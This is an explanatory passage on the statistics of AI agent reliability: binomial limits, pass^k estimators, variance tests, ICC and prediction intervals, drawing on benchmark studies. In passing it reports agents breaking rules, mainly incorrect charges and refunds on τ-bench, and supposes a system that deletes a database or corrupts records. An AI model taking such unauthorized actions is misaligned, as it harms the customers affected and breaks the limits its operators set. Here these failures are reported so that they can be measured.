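People who call a system reliable may mean any of at least four things: that it is likely to succeed on any given run, that its scores vary little between runs, that it succeeds every time on the same task, or that it rarely has severe failures, such as deleting a database.

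A paired t-test on average scores measures none of these. Suppose Y scores 70 on every run, while X scores 90 on 90% of runs and 40 on the rest, and a score below 50 counts as a failure. If ten pairs include one of X's failures, the differences are 20 nine times and −30 once. Their mean is 15 and their standard error is 5, so *t* is 3.0 and the p-value is 0.015. X's lead is statistically significant, but X fails on 10% of its runs and Y never fails. X's scores also vary more, and X has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵). If a score of 40 means that X corrupted a customer's records, most buyers should choose Y.

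Zhang and colleagues found a milder case on their corrected trade-records benchmark, where each model completed 50 runs and scores ranged from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924. But GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku never scored below 0.787. Haiku also averaged higher across its worst fifth of runs, at 0.799 to GPT-5's 0.720. However, 72% of GPT-5's runs reached 0.9, compared with 60% of Haiku's, so which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a bad run would do.

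Safety engineers use a broader definition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system can predict its own failures) and safety (how severe its failures are). The paper treats all four as separate from capability, so a weak system can still be reliable at what it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two agent benchmarks with five runs per task. Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

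Ten runs under identical conditions can't measure robustness. To measure robustness, the evaluator has to change the conditions deliberately, for example by rewording the instructions or making a tool fail.

### How often a system succeeds

If runs are independent and have the same chance of success, the binomial distribution gives exact confidence limits. The lower 95% limit is the success rate that would produce a result at least as good as the observed one 2.5% of the time. For ten successes in ten runs, this means *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.69. A perfect record is compatible with a system that fails on almost a third of its runs. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

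With a pass mark of 50, X and Y each pass eight of their ten runs in the invented data, even though X leads by 4.9 points. All four failures come from scenario 4. The ten runs are not independent evidence about other scenarios, so even the range from 44% to 97% is too narrow for a general claim.

To show that failures are rare, the evaluator needs enough successes in a row that the result would be unlikely if failures were common. At a failure rate of 10%, 29 successes in a row have a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. For low failure rates, the number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

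| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, no failures | Runs needed, one failure | Chance of no failure in ten runs at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 35% |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 90% |

The evaluator has to choose a column in advance. Someone who plans 29 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 46 gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a 10% failure rate would pass 7.2% of the time instead of at most 5%.

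Ten runs are also too few for most comparisons of success rates. Suppose X succeeds ten times in ten and Y seven times. If the systems were equally good, the chance that all three failures would be Y's is 120/1,140, or 0.105. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives 0.21, the p-value from Fisher's exact test for unpaired data. Pairing doesn't help, since McNemar's test for paired data gives 0.25. Even if X never failed and Y's true success rate were 70%, the difference would be significant by Fisher's test in only 15% of such comparisons.

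### Rare but severe failures

A system that causes serious harm on 1% of its runs has a 90% chance of completing ten runs without causing any. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. For rare, severe failures, limiting what the system can do or testing it in situations designed to provoke the failure is usually more practical.

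Evaluators should also record severity separately from success. An agent can take an unauthorized action and still finish the task, or fail without causing harm. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check full transcripts for broken rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. They warn that the model's judgments may be unreliable, but with only ten runs, a person can read every transcript.

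### How much the scores vary

Ten scores also give only a rough estimate of spread. If they are independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the observed one. This interval depends on normality much more than the t-test does, so it can be badly wrong for a system that occasionally scores far below its usual level.

For two independent sets of ten scores, the variances differ significantly at the 5% level only if the larger is more than 4.03 times the smaller. This means one system's standard deviation must be more than about twice the other's.

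Matched scores are usually correlated, so comparing their variances requires a different test. The *Pitman–Morgan test* uses the fact that the covariance between X + Y and X − Y equals Var(X) − Var(Y), so the two variances are equal exactly when the sums and differences are uncorrelated. The evaluator calculates a sum and a difference for each pair, then tests whether the correlation between the sums and differences is zero, with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom.

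For the ten invented pairs, the correlation is −0.70 and the p-value is 0.025, so Y's scores seem to vary more than X's. Most of the spread comes from differences between scenarios, and Y does especially badly on the hardest one, so this result doesn't show that Y is less consistent. When the same scenario is repeated, X varies more, with an average variance of 10.8 compared with 4.9 for Y. That difference isn't significant, because the ratio is 2.2 and would have to exceed 7.15 with five degrees of freedom for each system.

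To compare run-to-run noise, the evaluator must therefore compare repetitions of the same scenario. Ten scores from different scenarios mix noise with difficulty.

### Succeeding every time on the same task

A customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly for every customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced *pass^k* to measure this reliability as the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. The older *pass@k* requires only one success in *k* attempts, so it measures whether retries can find a solution.

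If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k equals *pᵏ*. An evaluator who has seen *c* successes in *m* attempts can estimate it as follows:

1. List every group of *k* different attempts. There are C(*m*, *k*) of them, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*.
2. Count the groups in which every attempt succeeded. There are C(*c*, *k*) of them.
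3. Divide the second number by the first: pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*).

Each group contains *k* independent attempts, so the probability that all of them succeed is *pᵏ*. The average over all groups has the same expected value, even though the groups overlap, so the estimate is unbiased. The estimate requires at least *k* attempts.

With nine successes in ten attempts and *k* = 5, the estimate is 126/252 = 0.5, because a random group of five attempts has a 50% chance of including the single failure.

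The simpler estimate (*c*/*m*)ᵏ, which here gives 0.9⁵ = 0.59, is too high on average. It treats attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. Suppose *p* = 0.5, *m* = 10 and *k* = 2. The two draws pick the same attempt one time in ten, so the average estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275, while the true value is 0.25.

| Successes in ten | Unbiased estimate of pass^5 | Simple estimate | 95% limits |
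|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 to 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.71 |

The limits in the last column are the exact limits for *p*, raised to the fifth power. They show that we learn very little about pass^5 from ten attempts at one task. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the estimate's standard error, which is 0.33 when *p* is 0.9. They also warn that the formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect record, which doesn't prove that the system always succeeds.

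Estimates over many tasks are more useful. The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the *k*th power ignores differences between tasks. For example, a system that succeeds on 80% of runs at every task has a pass^5 of 0.33, while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 0.80.

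In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts, and its pass^20, the chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts, was 47.5%. Kimi-K3's figures were 57.4% and 17.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30. These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the simple estimate used gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 instead of zero. Even so, if Opus had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be only about 0.03%, so it must solve many of the tasks nearly every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt but only 15.5% five times in a row.

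Changes in pass^k can also help explain why an average has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on the same business tasks. Its average success rate and estimated pass^k rose, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve. The average success rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them, though some of these declines are probably noise.

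An evaluator can compare the reliability of two systems by scoring each task across repeated runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved only if every run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test to the tasks. It also applies Wilcoxon's test to the number of successes per task, which can detect partial improvements. Both tests treat the task as the unit of analysis, so they need many tasks as well as repeated runs.

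In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) present a method for calculating pass^k when *k* is larger than the number of attempts. They estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks, then calculate pass^k from that distribution. They tested the method on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks. With ten attempts per task, its estimates of pass^60 were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple estimate. They recommend the unbiased estimate whenever there are at least *k* attempts. Their method needs many tasks, so it can't be used on an evaluation with only one.

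### Ten scenarios once, or one scenario ten times

If a system succeeds in all ten runs of one scenario, its success rate on that scenario is probably at least 69%, but its performance on other scenarios remains unknown. If the ten successes come from ten scenarios drawn independently from a larger set, its average success rate over that set is probably at least 69%. The evaluator still doesn't know how consistently the system succeeds on any one scenario.

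Running each scenario once can't show how consistent a system is, however many scenarios there are. The chance of success on a randomly drawn scenario is the average success rate over the whole set, no matter how much the rate varies between scenarios. A system that succeeds on 80% of runs at every scenario therefore produces the same pattern of results as one that always succeeds on 80% of scenarios and always fails on the rest.

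A second run of each scenario can distinguish the two systems, because both runs will succeed on about 64% of scenarios for the first system and 80% for the second. In the invented data, with a pass mark of 50, each system passes both trials in four of the five scenarios and fails both in the other. This pattern suggests that the results are consistent and one scenario is too hard, but two trials per scenario are too few to be sure.

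Related scenarios also make the binomial limits too narrow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that tasks within the same application share menus and navigation patterns, so ten such tasks are not ten independent trials.

### Separating difficulty from inconsistency

With repeated runs of several scenarios, an evaluator can calculate the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

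ICC = task variance/(task variance + run-to-run noise)

An ICC of 1 means each task gives the same result every time, so all the variation comes from difficulty, while an ICC of 0 means tasks don't differ in difficulty and all the variation is noise.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed the ICC as a standard measure for AI agents. They tested two models with web search on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, running each question 64 times. GAIA tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty.

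| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On the hardest questions, GPT-4o gave more consistent results than GPT-5 in the everyday sense, since it nearly always failed. The run-to-run variance implied by Mustahsan and colleagues' figures was about 0.094 for GPT-5, more than double GPT-4o's 0.043. They conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent on these questions because its ICC is twice as high. But its ICC is higher because it solved some of the questions much more often than others, whereas about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results was noise.

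The ICC also depends on the choice of tasks. X has an ICC of 0.97 over all five invented scenarios, but it would be 0.58 over only scenarios 2 and 5, which are about equally hard for X. Mustahsan and colleagues advise evaluators to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but an evaluator following this rule would reject a system that succeeded on 95% of runs at every task, because its ICC would be zero. Their other recommendation, to report the run-to-run variance alongside the ICC and accuracy, is more useful.

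ICC estimates from few trials tend to be too high. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was 0.428 with two trials per question, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with all 64. The calculation doesn't subtract the noise left in the question averages, which accounts for most of the decline. By the paper's estimate, the ICC settles after 8–16 trials on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that depends less on the mix of tasks. For each task with an observed success rate *p*, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average this over tasks. This measure also overestimates consistency when there are few trials. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but on average it scores 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten.

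### Predicting the next scenario

A buyer may care less about X's average lead than about what will happen on their own task. For the five scenario averages, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead is −1.85 to 11.65. A *prediction interval* instead gives a range for the difference on one new scenario:

mean ± cut-off × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new scenario's variation, and 1/*n* accounts for the uncertainty about the mean. With five scenarios, the interval is 4.9 ± 2.776 × 5.44 × √1.2, or −11.6 to 21.4. On a new scenario of the same kind, again averaged over two trials, Y could plausibly lead by 11 points or X by 21.

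Testing more scenarios would narrow the confidence interval toward a single value, but if the standard deviation stayed at 5.44, the prediction interval would always extend at least about 10.7 points to either side of the mean. An evaluator could therefore be certain that X is better on average and still not know which system will do better on the next task. Like the t-test, the prediction interval assumes normally distributed differences.

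### What ten runs can reveal

Ten runs usually expose frequent failures. If a system fails on 30% of its runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will fail. The chance is 89% at a failure rate of 20% and 65% at 10%.

Ten runs can refute a claim of high reliability much more easily than they can support one. If a developer claims a 99% success rate, two failures in ten runs are strong evidence against it, because a system that good would fail two or more times in only 0.4% of such tests. Ten successes would be only weak support for the claim, because a system with a true success rate of 90% would also produce them 35% of the time.

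Ten runs are also usually enough to reveal large inconsistencies within a system and large differences between systems. A system that succeeds half the time on a scenario will almost certainly have both successes and failures in ten runs. If X never fails and Y succeeds on 40% of runs, Fisher's test finds a significant difference in 83% of comparisons with ten runs each.

A few failures can be enough to find the cause, even when they are too few to measure the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o either solved a task about removing duplicate records or scored zero, so they ran the task 30 more times and read the transcripts. The model succeeded 14 times and failed 16 times. In every successful run, it at some point changed a page request that was off by one, while in every failed run it kept repeating the wrong number.
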